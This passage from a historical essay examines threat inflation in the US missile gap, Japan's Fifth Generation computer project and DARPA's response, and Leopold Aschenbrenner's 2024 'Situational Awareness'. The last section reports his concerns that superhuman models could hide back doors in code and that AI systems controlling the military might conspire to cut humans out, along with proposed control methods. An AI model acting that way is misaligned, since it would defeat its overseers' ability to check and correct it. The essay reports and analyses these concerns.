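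Eisenhower thanked the panel warmly but wanted neither panic nor complacency. He said that leaders in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme regardless of its effect on their population, and that Americans could not. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought the United States would lose its European allies if it built shelters and they could not. Budget officials later calculated that the country could pay for the most urgent measures over five years and still have a surplus, but their calculation left out the shelters.

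Sprague gave the most worrying evidence to a smaller group in the president's office. He said that on a recent day when SAC was not on alert, relatively few of its aircraft could have taken off within the likely warning time. SAC had improved since, he said, but the weakness still needed urgent correction. This was the soundest part of the case for alarm. The weakness existed however many missiles the Soviet Union had, because bombers parked in the open at a few bases are easy to destroy.

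Eisenhower ended the council meeting by wondering how long its business could be kept secret. According to the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), the panel's conclusions soon reached the press, but the report itself remained secret until 1973. Americans argued about it for years, though very few of them could read it.

### Where the figure of 500 came from

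American intelligence agencies recorded their joint judgments in National Intelligence Estimates. In December 1957 they expected the Soviet Union to have up to 10 prototype ICBMs by mid-1959 at the latest. They thought it could have 100 about a year after the first ones, and 500 two or at most three years after them. They called 500 missiles a "substantial operational capability" and stated in a footnote that they had chosen the number arbitrarily.

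In August 1958 they gave the same sequence with slightly later dates: 10 missiles in 1959, 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Another footnote, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, warned that these numbers measured Soviet industrial capacity and did "not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles".

Few people who cited the figure of 500 mentioned the footnote. The analysts made it easy to leave out by also writing that Soviet planners intended to have a sizeable ICBM force as early as practicable, although the analysts had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy one. Anyone who combined that intention with the Soviet capacity would naturally expect 500 missiles.

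According to Kaplan, the number came from an Air Force intelligence forecast of 500 bombers. When the bombers failed to appear, Air Force intelligence changed the word to "ICBMs" and kept the figure. The estimates give no source for the number, which their authors called arbitrary. They may have called it that because it was borrowed, or simply because they wanted a round number.

The analysts could not yet check their forecast. In November 1958, the CIA (1958) admitted that it had too little evidence to judge the size or pace of the Soviet programme. It also calculated that even a programme to deploy 500 missiles would so far have involved too little activity for American intelligence to notice.

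### Symington, Kennedy and Eisenhower's silence

By the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Air Force officers began to say that the true number was much higher and that someone was keeping it from Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. Colonel Thomas Lanphier took the story to Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who had been secretary of the Air Force and hoped to run for president. Lanphier had once been Symington's assistant and now worked for the president of Convair, which made the Atlas, America's first ICBM.

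In August the two men met Dulles. Lanphier pointed out that Convair had to test a missile at least twenty times before calling it reliable. If the Soviet Union had made only six tests, it could not have 100 missiles ready by 1959 or 1960. He was right, and this should have made him doubt the forecast, but he doubted the count of tests instead. An intelligence committee looked into his claim, found nothing to support it, and suggested that his sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles.

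Symington nevertheless wrote to Eisenhower on 29 August that the intelligence agencies were misleading him. Two weeks earlier John F. Kennedy, then a senator running for re-election, had said that the country could afford "the steps necessary to close the missile gap". In 1959 the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop wrote that classified intelligence put the Soviet force as high as 1,500 missiles by 1963. Even the Air Force's forecast, completed a few months later, was only 800 missiles by mid-1963.

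Experts outside the government had a similar problem. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, stopped receiving the national estimates after 1958 and got its figures from the Air Force alone. Its analysts tried to be careful by testing their conclusions against a Soviet attack with only 150 or 250 missiles, but they did not know that some agencies had begun to expect far fewer. In January 1959, one of these analysts, Albert Wohlstetter, published an influential article, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which argued that the number of missiles on each side mattered less than whether American forces could survive a first strike and hit back. Kaplan replies that Wohlstetter still relied on the high estimates to judge how soon American forces would be vulnerable to such a strike.

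Eisenhower was sceptical because he remembered the bomber gap. He had his staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, find out why that forecast was wrong, and Goodpaster reported that it rested on a series of false assumptions about production. But the president could not explain his confidence in public without revealing how the United States spied on Soviet missiles. He told Symington only that Air Force sources could not know everything. He did not tell Symington or anyone else in Congress about the U-2 or the American radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet tests.

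Secrecy protected the flights, but it also meant Eisenhower had to ask the public to trust him over senators who cited figures. Publishing the photographs would not have settled the matter, because they covered too little of the Soviet Union. He had stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, after Soviet protests and in the hope of an arms control agreement.

### The estimates of 1960

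During 1959 the intelligence agencies began to doubt their estimates of the Soviet missile programme. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written inside the CIA, describes a meeting of a panel of outside experts that August. When the panel met the previous November, it had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by July, but there were only 15 more by August. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, although it still thought that 400 to 500 missiles might be ready by late 1962.

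The agencies adopted this view in their next main estimate, completed on 9 February 1960. They also began to count launchers, because a missile without one is useless in a first attack. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* gives an estimate of 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. The majority forecast 350 to 450 for mid-1963, and the Air Force forecast 640. The Air Force thought Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and that cost and practical difficulty would not stop them.

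In January, Thomas Gates, the secretary of defence, told Congress that there was no missile gap. He explained that analysts now asked what the Soviet Union intended to do, not only what it could do. The new method was an improvement, but his predecessor had said a year earlier that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States, so Gates appeared to have removed the gap by changing the question. Dulles had to defend the method on 29 January at a long and hostile hearing chaired by Senator Lyndon Johnson. Symington accused the administration of manipulating intelligence to mislead the public.

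Dulles left the hearing angry and ordered a new search for Soviet missile bases. The Air Force gave up its closely held list of suspected sites only under pressure. A working group examined about 95 places, could confirm only the test range, and rated none of the others "probable". The CIA also asked American contractors what it took to install missiles. By that standard, a force of 500 missiles would have needed as many as 500,000 construction workers, and it was hard to believe that so many people could work unseen.

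The Air Force replied that intelligence analysts were missing the evidence. Officers at SAC claimed the missiles were inside barns and medieval monasteries. One of them, George Keegan, had trained in a group whose job, Kaplan writes, was to imagine horrifying things the Russians might be doing and then look for proof.

On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two of the most likely missile sites, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. The intelligence agencies could not agree on a single forecast in their next estimate, issued in August. Dulles forecast 400 Soviet launchers for mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. In a footnote to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the Army's intelligence chief objected that his colleagues were dismissing negative evidence as insufficient, and that this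 led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, but the Army had as good a financial reason to forecast a low number as the Air Force had to forecast a high one, which was partly why many officials had ignored the Army and Navy.

### What the satellites found

Later that August a satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. The programme, code-named Corona, covered more ground in that one mission than all 24 U-2 flights had. A December mission photographed a missile site at Plesetsk, in northern Russia. In the spring of 1961 Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. He said that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted people to think he had a huge ICBM force, when it hardly existed. Sharper satellite pictures followed that summer.

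In June 1961 the agencies still estimated 50 to 100 launchers. By 6 September, officials thought this "probably too high", according to a memorandum published by the State Department. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), dated 21 September, lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25.

The table compares the main forecasts with the launcher numbers that Parkinson and Potter report from later analysis of the whole Soviet programme. The first two estimates are for missiles and the others are for launchers.

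| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Main forecast | Air Force forecast | Launchers later found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1962 | 500 | no separate figure | 4 in mid-1960, 38 in mid-1962 |
| August 1958 | 1961 or 1962 | 500 | no separate figure | 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |
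| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 (CIA director) | 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 4 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 4 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 | about 250 | 91 |

With good photographs the majority even predicted the force of 1963 correctly.

The Soviet Union had made few ICBMs because the first model was enormous, needed fuel that crews could not leave in the tank for long, and required a great deal of equipment at each site. American analysts concluded in 1961 that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile. In October 1960 one of these smaller missiles exploded on its launch pad during its first test. Clandestine sources later reported that hundreds of people had been killed or injured, and the test range stood idle for three months.

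The Soviet Union did have a large force of missiles that could not reach the United States. The September estimate was 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. Estimates of this force had been about right all along, and they played little part in the American argument.

### Honest mistake or deliberate exaggeration?

*The New York Times* declared soon afterwards that the same people had manufactured both the bomber gap and the missile gap. A contemporary article, *Where the Missile Gap Went*, quoted such verdicts sceptically. Historians still disagree about this. Parkinson and Potter treat the forecasts mainly as an honest mistake, because the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM and analysts reasonably took this as a sign that it would deploy the missile widely. Kaplan puts much more weight on the Air Force's budget and on a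 belief about Soviet aims that no evidence could change.

The figures support both accounts, each for a different part of the error. In February 1960 the Air Force's forecast for mid-1961 fell inside the range that the other agencies accepted. Even the Army and Navy expected about 140 launchers, 35 times the actual number, and neither service had anything to gain from a Soviet missile force of that size. Budgets cannot explain an error that every agency made, but they explain more of what happened later, when the Army and Navy cut their forecasts and the Air Force raised its own on the same evidence.

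The Air Force's dissent of September 1961 is the clearest example of threat inflation. By then satellites had covered more than half of the areas where missile bases were most likely. The Air Force still estimated that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers, partly because its "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". The officers may well have believed this argument, but it relies on the same circular reasoning that Kaufmann found in the case against Iraq.

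In February 1959 Khrushchev boasted that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs. Proctor, whose team had shown that the bomber gap did not exist, and his colleague Roland Inlow accepted this as fact in a paper that June. They had some excuse, since earlier Soviet announcements about rockets had generally proved accurate. The claim made Khrushchev look stronger for several years, and the United States corrected its estimates only as his confrontation with the West over Berlin was nearing its peak.

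### What Kennedy knew

Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the charge that the Republicans had let American defences weaken. Dulles briefed him on Soviet missiles that summer, and some writers have concluded that he knew there was no gap and used the issue anyway. Dulles's own account, which Day quotes in *Of myths and missiles*, makes the briefing sound less decisive, because when Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles told him that this was a question for the Defense Department.

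A franker answer from Dulles might not have reassured Kennedy. Dulles believed that summer that the Soviet Union would have 400 launchers by mid-1963. The forecast for mid-1961 was at least 140, while American plans a few years earlier had called for only 65 Atlas missiles in 1961. The official figures pointed to a coming gap in ICBMs, although American bombers and submarines more than made up for it. Kennedy can be blamed for presenting a disputed forecast as a fact, but nobody in Washington could yet have proved him wrong. According to the historian Christopher Preble, the scientist Jerome Wiesner told Kennedy after the election that the gap was a fiction. Kennedy answered with a single swear word, sounding more angry than relieved. His anger could mean that he had believed in the gap, or that he saw how the news would hurt him.

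The new secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, had looked at the satellite photographs himself. In early February 1961, at what Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* calls a background briefing, he told reporters that there was no missile gap, or that if there was one, it favoured the United States. The story caused an uproar, and Republicans called the gap the "grand deception" of the campaign. On 8 February Kennedy told a press conference that it was too early to judge whether there was a gap.

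Reeves writes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that Kennedy was lying. Kennedy did know what McNamara thought, but his answer also accurately described the official intelligence, which did not settle the question for another seven months. *Time* observed that honest experts could reach very different estimates of an enemy's missiles.

### What the alarm paid for

According to Bird and Bird, Sputnik and the fear of a gap led the government to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at the same time. The government also put new money into science teaching and student aid. On 30 January 1961, days before McNamara's briefing, Kennedy ordered faster production of Polaris, a missile that submarines could fire from under water. He ordered a second increase on 28 March, after McNamara, his secretary of defence, had denied the gap. *Promise and Power* (Shapley, 2013)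 gives the new total as 29 submarines with 464 missiles.

Polaris was nevertheless a sensible answer to the danger that Sprague had described. Soviet forces could not easily find a submarine, so a president would have less need to launch in a hurry. The Minuteman, a new ICBM that the Air Force planned to put in scattered underground shelters, also reduced that need. Both made a surprise attack less attractive whether the Soviet Union had 4 missiles or 400.

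SAC's planners argued that each additional Soviet missile increased the number of missiles America needed, both because it gave them another target to hit and because it could destroy American missiles before they were fired. If no one could be sure how many Soviet missiles were hidden, the American requirement had no upper limit. The Air Force, whose next ICBM was the Minuteman, used the high estimates to argue for several thousand ICBMs.

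The Air Force was also selective about remedies. It accepted the advice to spread its bombers over more bases and to keep some in the air, which gave it a case for more aircraft and for replacing them sooner. It successfully resisted the advice to put bombers in hardened shelters. Officers said the shelters might cost $10 billion or more and might not work. Kaplan thinks their real objection was that shelters would weaken the case for dispersal and airborne patrols.

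Others gained too. The Navy got its submarines sooner, and belief in a large Soviet programme improved Convair's chances of further contracts. Kennedy won the election, though no one can say how many votes the missile gap brought him. The CIA, which had been largely shut out of military intelligence, won a permanent place in it by correcting the Air Force's estimates.

In February 1960 the analysts had predicted that the growing number of protected American launch sites would cause a "steep increase" in the number of ICBMs the Soviet Union needed after 1961. A later estimate from the State Department's files put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964, more than twice the number a year earlier. The American build-up was probably only part of the reason, since Soviet engineers had begun work on the new missiles by 1958 and Penkovsky had warned that large numbers would come eventually.

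In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson, who had questioned Dulles harshly in 1960, spoke to a gathering and asked not to be quoted. He said that satellites had shown American guesses about Soviet missiles to be "way off" and that "we were building things we didn't need to build."

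## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the American response, 1981–1992

The next country to alarm the United States was an ally, Japan. Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips, and in October 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build intelligent computers. Over the next six years, the United States funded faster AI research of its own, relaxed its competition law for companies that did research together, and put tariffs on Japanese goods. Fear of Japanese AI explains only part of this response, because the two countries were also in a separate dispute over memory chip prices.

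### What Japan announced

Engineers counted four generations of computers, from vacuum tubes to dense microchips, and Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted to build the fifth. These machines would converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn, and draw conclusions. The government planned to spend about $450 million over the decade and expected companies to match or double that, according to *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), a magazine version of their 1983 book.

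The design combined parallel computing, in which many processors work on a problem at once, with logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them.

An institute called ICOT opened in Tokyo in April 1982 under Kazuhiro Fuchi, who insisted that his researchers be under 35. Eight electronics firms and two national laboratories lent him forty researchers. When Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck visited that August, they saw a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a larger machine elsewhere. They also learned that some of the firms expected the project to embarrass Japan and had sent people only because the ministry pressured them.

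The ministry hoped the project would give Japan "bargaining power" in trade and show that its engineers could do original work. In a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), the American AI pioneer John McCarthy described the project as one attempt by Japan to stop copying and produce its own share of science.

### The warning and its authors

Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, had helped pioneer expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules and reason from them. McCorduck had written a history of AI. They argued that knowledge was becoming the main source of national wealth and that intelligent machines would multiply it. Japan, they warned, might gain an "unequivocal advantage over the rest of the world" by the middle of the 1990s, and even partial success would put it far ahead in the information business. They also warned that American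 industry, living standards and defence would suffer if the United States let the technology slip away, and urged the country to act "at once".

Lehmann-Haupt (1983), reviewing the book for the New York Times, wrote that it pointed "with a trembling finger" at Japan's commitment. ICOT had not yet built anything that could justify such alarm. The book based its case on the ministry's plans, Fuchi's character, Japan's success in other industries and what it called the country's national passion for knowledge. It reported the bare room and the reluctant firms but gave them little weight. It treated a plan as a forecast, much as Americans had treated Soviet missile capacity in the late 1950s.

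Feigenbaum took the warning to the House science committee. He told members that the "era of reasoning machines is inevitable" and recommended the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) as one of the bodies that could respond. President Eisenhower had created DARPA after Sputnik, and it had funded Feigenbaum's research for years. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives a detailed account of this history and is often critical of DARPA, which commissioned the book and later withdrew its funding.

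Feigenbaum also had a commercial stake. He sat on the board of IntelliGenetics, a company founded in 1980 to sell access to a program for molecular biologists, and held a significant block of its stock. By late 1983 the company was running out of money, and at Feigenbaum's suggestion it applied to DARPA's new AI programme. In 1984, renamed IntelliCorp, it won a $1,286,781 contract to develop a general-purpose expert system. Further DARPA work brought it about $2.8 million over five years. Teknowledge, another company Feigenbaum had helped found, won a contract for the same kind of software.

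None of this shows that Feigenbaum was insincere. He had worked on expert systems for almost twenty years and had good reason to think they mattered. Many colleagues nevertheless compared him to Chicken Little. Michael Dertouzos, who directed the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was as worried as Feigenbaum, and his laboratory also depended on DARPA. He feared that Japanese companies would bring American discoveries to market first. "I got on the horn and started screaming," he recalled.

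### How DARPA used the threat

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had his own reasons for wanting more money. He thought chips, computer design and AI software were all ready for rapid progress, and that budget cuts in the 1970s had left good researchers without enough support. He made his case to Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was announcing its project.

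In a written proposal in September 1982, Kahn asked for up to $730 million over six years and justified the request by citing competition with Japan. He argued that Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade and that AI was "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

Cooper and Kahn visited the Fifth Generation project and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper thought the project's main purpose was machine translation, but he still invoked the Japanese threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later told Roland and Shiman, adding that he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. He said that he had gone to Japan to collect material for it.

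The Air Force may have believed its claims about Soviet missiles, but Cooper's admission makes this a case of threat inflation even in Rosenberg's narrow sense. Still, Cooper was exaggerating a danger that Congress already took seriously. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, told him that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. DARPA had asked for $50 million for the programme's first year, and Battista recommended "a substantially higher" sum. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book was probably not the main source of Battista's alarm, since his examples were cars and microelectronics and the New York Times did not review the book until August.

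President Reagan signed the funding into law on 8 December 1983. By then DARPA had changed its public justification. A May draft had replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the rival, and the final plan, *Strategic computing*, presented the programme as a response to "certain critical problems in defense". Cooper had insisted on a military product for each service because he did not think Congress would pay for research alone. The Army would get a driverless scout vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The Air Force would get an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system to help commanders plan battles.

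The alarm about Japan helped persuade Congress to fund the Strategic Computing Initiative but did not create it. Kahn wanted the programme anyway, and Reagan was already raising defence spending quickly. Without the alarm, Congress might have approved less money or taken longer to do so. As it was, DARPA's annual spending on AI rose from $14 million to $44 million.

Two experts on a Pentagon advisory panel doubted that the field could use so much money well. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that nobody was ready to solve. The panel's report appeared in December 1984, a year into the programme.

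### Looser rules for joint research

American computer companies organized their own response. Early in 1982 William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando, partly because Dertouzos had been writing to company presidents about Japan. They formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), where researchers from competing firms would work together on software, computer design and chips. Joining cost $150,000 at first and later $1 million. Nineteen companies had joined when MCC opened in September 1983, and they invested $300 million in it over the next eight years.

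Antitrust law made such cooperation risky, because a court could treat an agreement between competitors as a conspiracy and award three times the damage the agreement had caused. IBM and AT&T, which had both recently faced antitrust cases, stayed out of MCC, perhaps for that reason. In June 1983 House members held two days of hearings, which the House Committee on Science and Technology published as *Japanese technological advances and possible United States responses using research joint ventures* (1984).

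Under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, a joint venture that registered with the government would have to pay antitrust damages only for the actual harm it caused, one-third of the previous maximum. By 1991, companies had registered more than 173 ventures.

The act was a limited form of deregulation. It did not repeal any safety rule, and people harmed by a joint venture could still sue. Large companies gained most directly, because they could now share the cost of research with less legal risk. MCC had opened a year before the act passed, so the act did not make it possible. AI was only one of the reasons for MCC and the act. Japanese companies had caught up in chips with the help of government-organized joint research, and American executives wanted something similar without the government in charge.

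### The dispute over memory chips

The trade measures arose instead from American chip makers' complaints that Japanese firms were dumping memory chips, or selling them abroad for less than they cost to make. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Japanese High Tech Challenge*, a television discussion of the 64K memory chip, an industry spokesman named Davis said that Japanese firms charged far less for the chip than American companies spent to make it, but he admitted that he did not know the Japanese firms' costs. The interviewer replied that many people thought Japan simply made a better chip.

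By 1986 the American and Japanese governments were in a major dispute over chip prices in the United States and other countries (Hart, 1987, *The Origins of the U.S.-Japanese Semiconductor Dispute*). That year Japan agreed to end dumping in every market and to help foreign firms win 20 percent of its chip market within five years. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1994) attributes the agreement to well-organized American chip makers and compliant trade officials.

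On 27 March 1987 Reagan announced 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports because, he said, Japan had broken the agreement. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, calls this the first and largest such retaliation against Japan since the Second World War.

The military argument came late in this dispute. According to the Cato Institute, a Pentagon advisory board reported in February 1987, months after the agreement, that there were defence reasons to protect American chip makers. A trade bill then before Congress included $500 million over five years for Sematech, a government-industry consortium to improve chip manufacturing.

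Chip makers would have made the same complaint even if MITI had never mentioned AI. The chip dispute influenced the AI debate more than the reverse, since Japan's success with memory chips made it easier to believe that Japan could also lead in AI. Kahn had used that comparison in his proposal.

The agreement also did little to hold Japan back. It set a minimum price for memory chips, and Japanese firms made about 90 percent of them, so they collected most of the extra profit. American computer makers had to pay the minimum price, but their competitors in Japan did not. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that the price floor hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. American computer makers, whose future Feigenbaum and McCorduck had worried about, eventually forced their government to drop it. Today's chip controls limit what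 a rival can buy rather than setting the price at which it sells.

### What the two programmes achieved

The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without achieving most of what it had promised. A New York Times report from that June, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, put the cost at $400 million. The Japanese government offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. Japan's computer companies did not want the technology, because the industry had moved in another direction since 1982. The project did train hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. Fuchi remarked that critics who had once called him reckless now complained that he had missed such grand goals.

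DARPA spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, on top of its normal computing budget. It did not achieve machine intelligence either. Roland and Shiman report very uneven results:

| Part of the programme | Result |
|---|---|
| Driverless scout vehicle | Cancelled, though Carnegie Mellon University continued related research |
| Pilot's assistant | Cancelled after producing some useful components |
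| Naval battle planning | Two expert systems that the Navy used |
| General-purpose expert system | Failed, because its abilities could not be combined in one program |
| Computer vision | Fell well short of its goals |
| Speech and language | Met or exceeded their goals |
| Computers with many processors | Worked, but were very hard to program for most tasks |

By the late 1980s DARPA had quietly shifted its focus from building intelligent machines to building fast ones. Congress never asked it to explain what had happened to the original goals.

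The best evidence that the programme was not a waste is DART, a scheduling program that helped the military organize its transport in the 1991 Gulf War. Supporters say that DART alone repaid everything Strategic Computing spent on AI. Roland and Shiman repeat this claim but give no calculation. DARPA also paid for a service that manufactured chips from university researchers' designs, which helped train a generation of chip designers.

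Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no money, and wonders what Strategic Computing might have achieved if it had supported networks instead of AI. Kahn had considered networking central to his plan, but a colleague kept it out of the programme until the late 1980s. Bowen's comparison benefits from hindsight, and the web ran on networks that DARPA had helped to create. *ARPA and SCI*, a later review of Roland and Shiman's book, judges that it was too early for many of the programme's goals. That judgment is harder to dismiss, because Brooks had said much the same in 1984.

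Roland and Shiman think DARPA probably spent the money as well as any government research programme would have. That seems fair, since most ambitious research fails and this programme produced several things that people used. Those results are also why "capture" is the wrong word for the programme. The money helped DARPA, its researchers and Feigenbaum's companies, but it also paid for the skills Americans were afraid of losing.

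It is much less clear that the American programme kept Japan from winning. The American lead in AI and software grew during the decade, but many other programmes and private companies contributed to that growth. The Japanese project had also chosen a technical approach that diverged from the market before the United States responded.

### The people who feared the machines

Almost everyone in this debate was afraid of losing money, jobs or military strength to another country. Going faster is at least a direct response to the danger of falling behind, but it is a less obvious response to danger from the technology itself, which only a few people in the 1980s were warning about.

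Some of them belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that began in 1981 as an electronic discussion at a Xerox laboratory in California. Its members objected to Strategic Computing because it would produce weapons that could kill without a human decision. They asked how a driverless vehicle, once armed, would recognize its own side's soldiers, or women and children in its path. They worried even more that unreliable software might one day control nuclear weapons.

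Their campaign did not slow the programme. According to Roland and Shiman, it improved Strategic Computing's reputation in the Pentagon, where officers imagined the same fighting machines as the critics and wanted them.

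## "Situational Awareness" and the call for an AI Manhattan Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay. He had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He feared both a rival country and the systems themselves, which he thought might escape human control. He concluded that the safest course was for the United States to build them first, quickly and under government direction.

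### The argument for "The Project"

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) estimated that AI developers were roughly tripling the computing power behind their models each year and that better algorithms added a similar gain, so that effective computing power grew about tenfold a year. By his account, AI had advanced from the level of a preschool child to that of a clever high school student in the four years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4. He argued that another jump of that size would bring AGI by 2027, which he called "strikingly plausible".

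AGI could then do the work of AI researchers. With hundreds of millions of copies running, a decade of progress in algorithms might take a year or less. Aschenbrenner called this an intelligence explosion, which would produce superintelligence, AI far smarter than any person.

Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that this timetable rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The essay's forecasts about computing and energy have held up better than its forecasts about politics, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of its predictions.

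In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military consequences of a lead in superintelligence. He writes that the American-led coalition, with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and killed at least 20,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be just as decisive, because AI scientists would fit decades of weapons research into that time. A country with that lead could defeat even a nuclear power, he argues, by using better sensors to find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones to disable its missiles.

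Much of the case for a race depends on the claim that superintelligence would be more than another very useful technology. Otherwise, the United States could fall behind in AI and make up for it elsewhere, as Aschenbrenner concedes it could with hypersonic missiles.

Aschenbrenner rated China's best models level with those of second-tier American companies, and he thought its leaders had probably not yet grasped what AGI would mean. But he expected them to grasp it soon, and then to have two ways of catching up. China could build larger data centres, because it had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the whole United States has. It could also steal the algorithms or a finished model.

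Aschenbrenner warned in *Lock Down the Labs* that AI secrets would be easy to steal. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones, the companies did almost no background checks, and employees talked about their work at parties in San Francisco. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any AI lab, admitted that its security was at level 0 on a scale that runs to 4. He wanted isolated data centres, strict vetting and help from the intelligence agencies. He accepted that this would slow American research, because he thought 90 percent of the speed with the secrets safe was better than full speed with everything stolen. This advice makes sense even to someone who rejects the rest of the essay, because the same measures would keep a dangerous model away from terrorists and North Korea.

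Aschenbrenner concluded in *The Project* that private companies could not manage superintelligence, because they could not hold off a determined foreign intelligence service and no chief executive should command what might be the most powerful weapon ever built. He expected the leading labs to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort by 2027 or 2028, with Congress providing trillions of dollars for chips and power. The government would not have to nationalize the labs, and might work with them as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

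He predicted that "the first genuinely terrifying demonstrations of AI" would help bring this about. His examples were a model that helps novices make biological weapons and one that hacks critical systems on its own. He expected such evidence of danger to help convince Washington that it needed a crash programme to build more AI.

### Losing control, and the value of a lead

In *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner explains why the usual way of training AI to behave would stop working for superhuman models. People rate a model's answers, and training reinforces the ones they approve of. But if a superhuman model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, no human rater can tell whether the code hides a back door. Developers would then have no reliable way to teach a model even simple rules, such as not to lie or break the law. He thought AI systems with control of the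 military might one day "conspire to cut out the humans".

He still thought the problem was solvable. Researchers would first learn to control models somewhat more capable than people, for example by having one AI check another's work and by reading the models' written reasoning. They would then have millions of these trusted models work on controlling the next, more capable ones. But the speed frightened him. During an intelligence explosion, models might go from human level to far beyond it in less than a year, and the first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

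The lead over China matters because it would give the United States time to work on safety. If the United States were only one or two months ahead, it could not stop to check its models without risking its lead. With a lead of one or two years, it could spend an extra six months on safety research during the intelligence explosion and still finish first.

Aschenbrenner called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", because a country that broke it could win a decisive advantage within months. He would offer China a deal only once an American victory was certain. Under it, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

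Aschenbrenner's argument is better than a plain call for speed, because he wants to go fast early in order to be able to slow down later. It works only if the American build-out lengthens the lead over China instead of speeding up both countries, and if whoever has the lead is willing to use it for safety. Aschenbrenner himself had doubts about the second condition. He wrote that no lab had shown much willingness to make serious sacrifices for safety, and he was not confident that a government project would be competent.

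### Was there a Chinese project?

The idea of an AI Manhattan Project predates the essay. From 2017, Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its chief executive, repeatedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things," according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. The story comes from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker profile of Altman, which they discuss with Klonick in the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

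Intelligence agencies found no evidence of the alleged Chinese programme, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*. An official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

That official is anonymous, and the verdict became public about nine years after Altman first made the claim. Futurism reports it as a finding that Altman made the story up, but a lack of evidence does not prove that, and he may have believed a rumour. The Chinese government did publish a plan in 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030, but a general plan for AI is very different from a crash programme to build AGI. Altman was asking for billions of dollars and presented the threat as far more certain than his evidence allowed, which is threat inflation whether or not he believed it.

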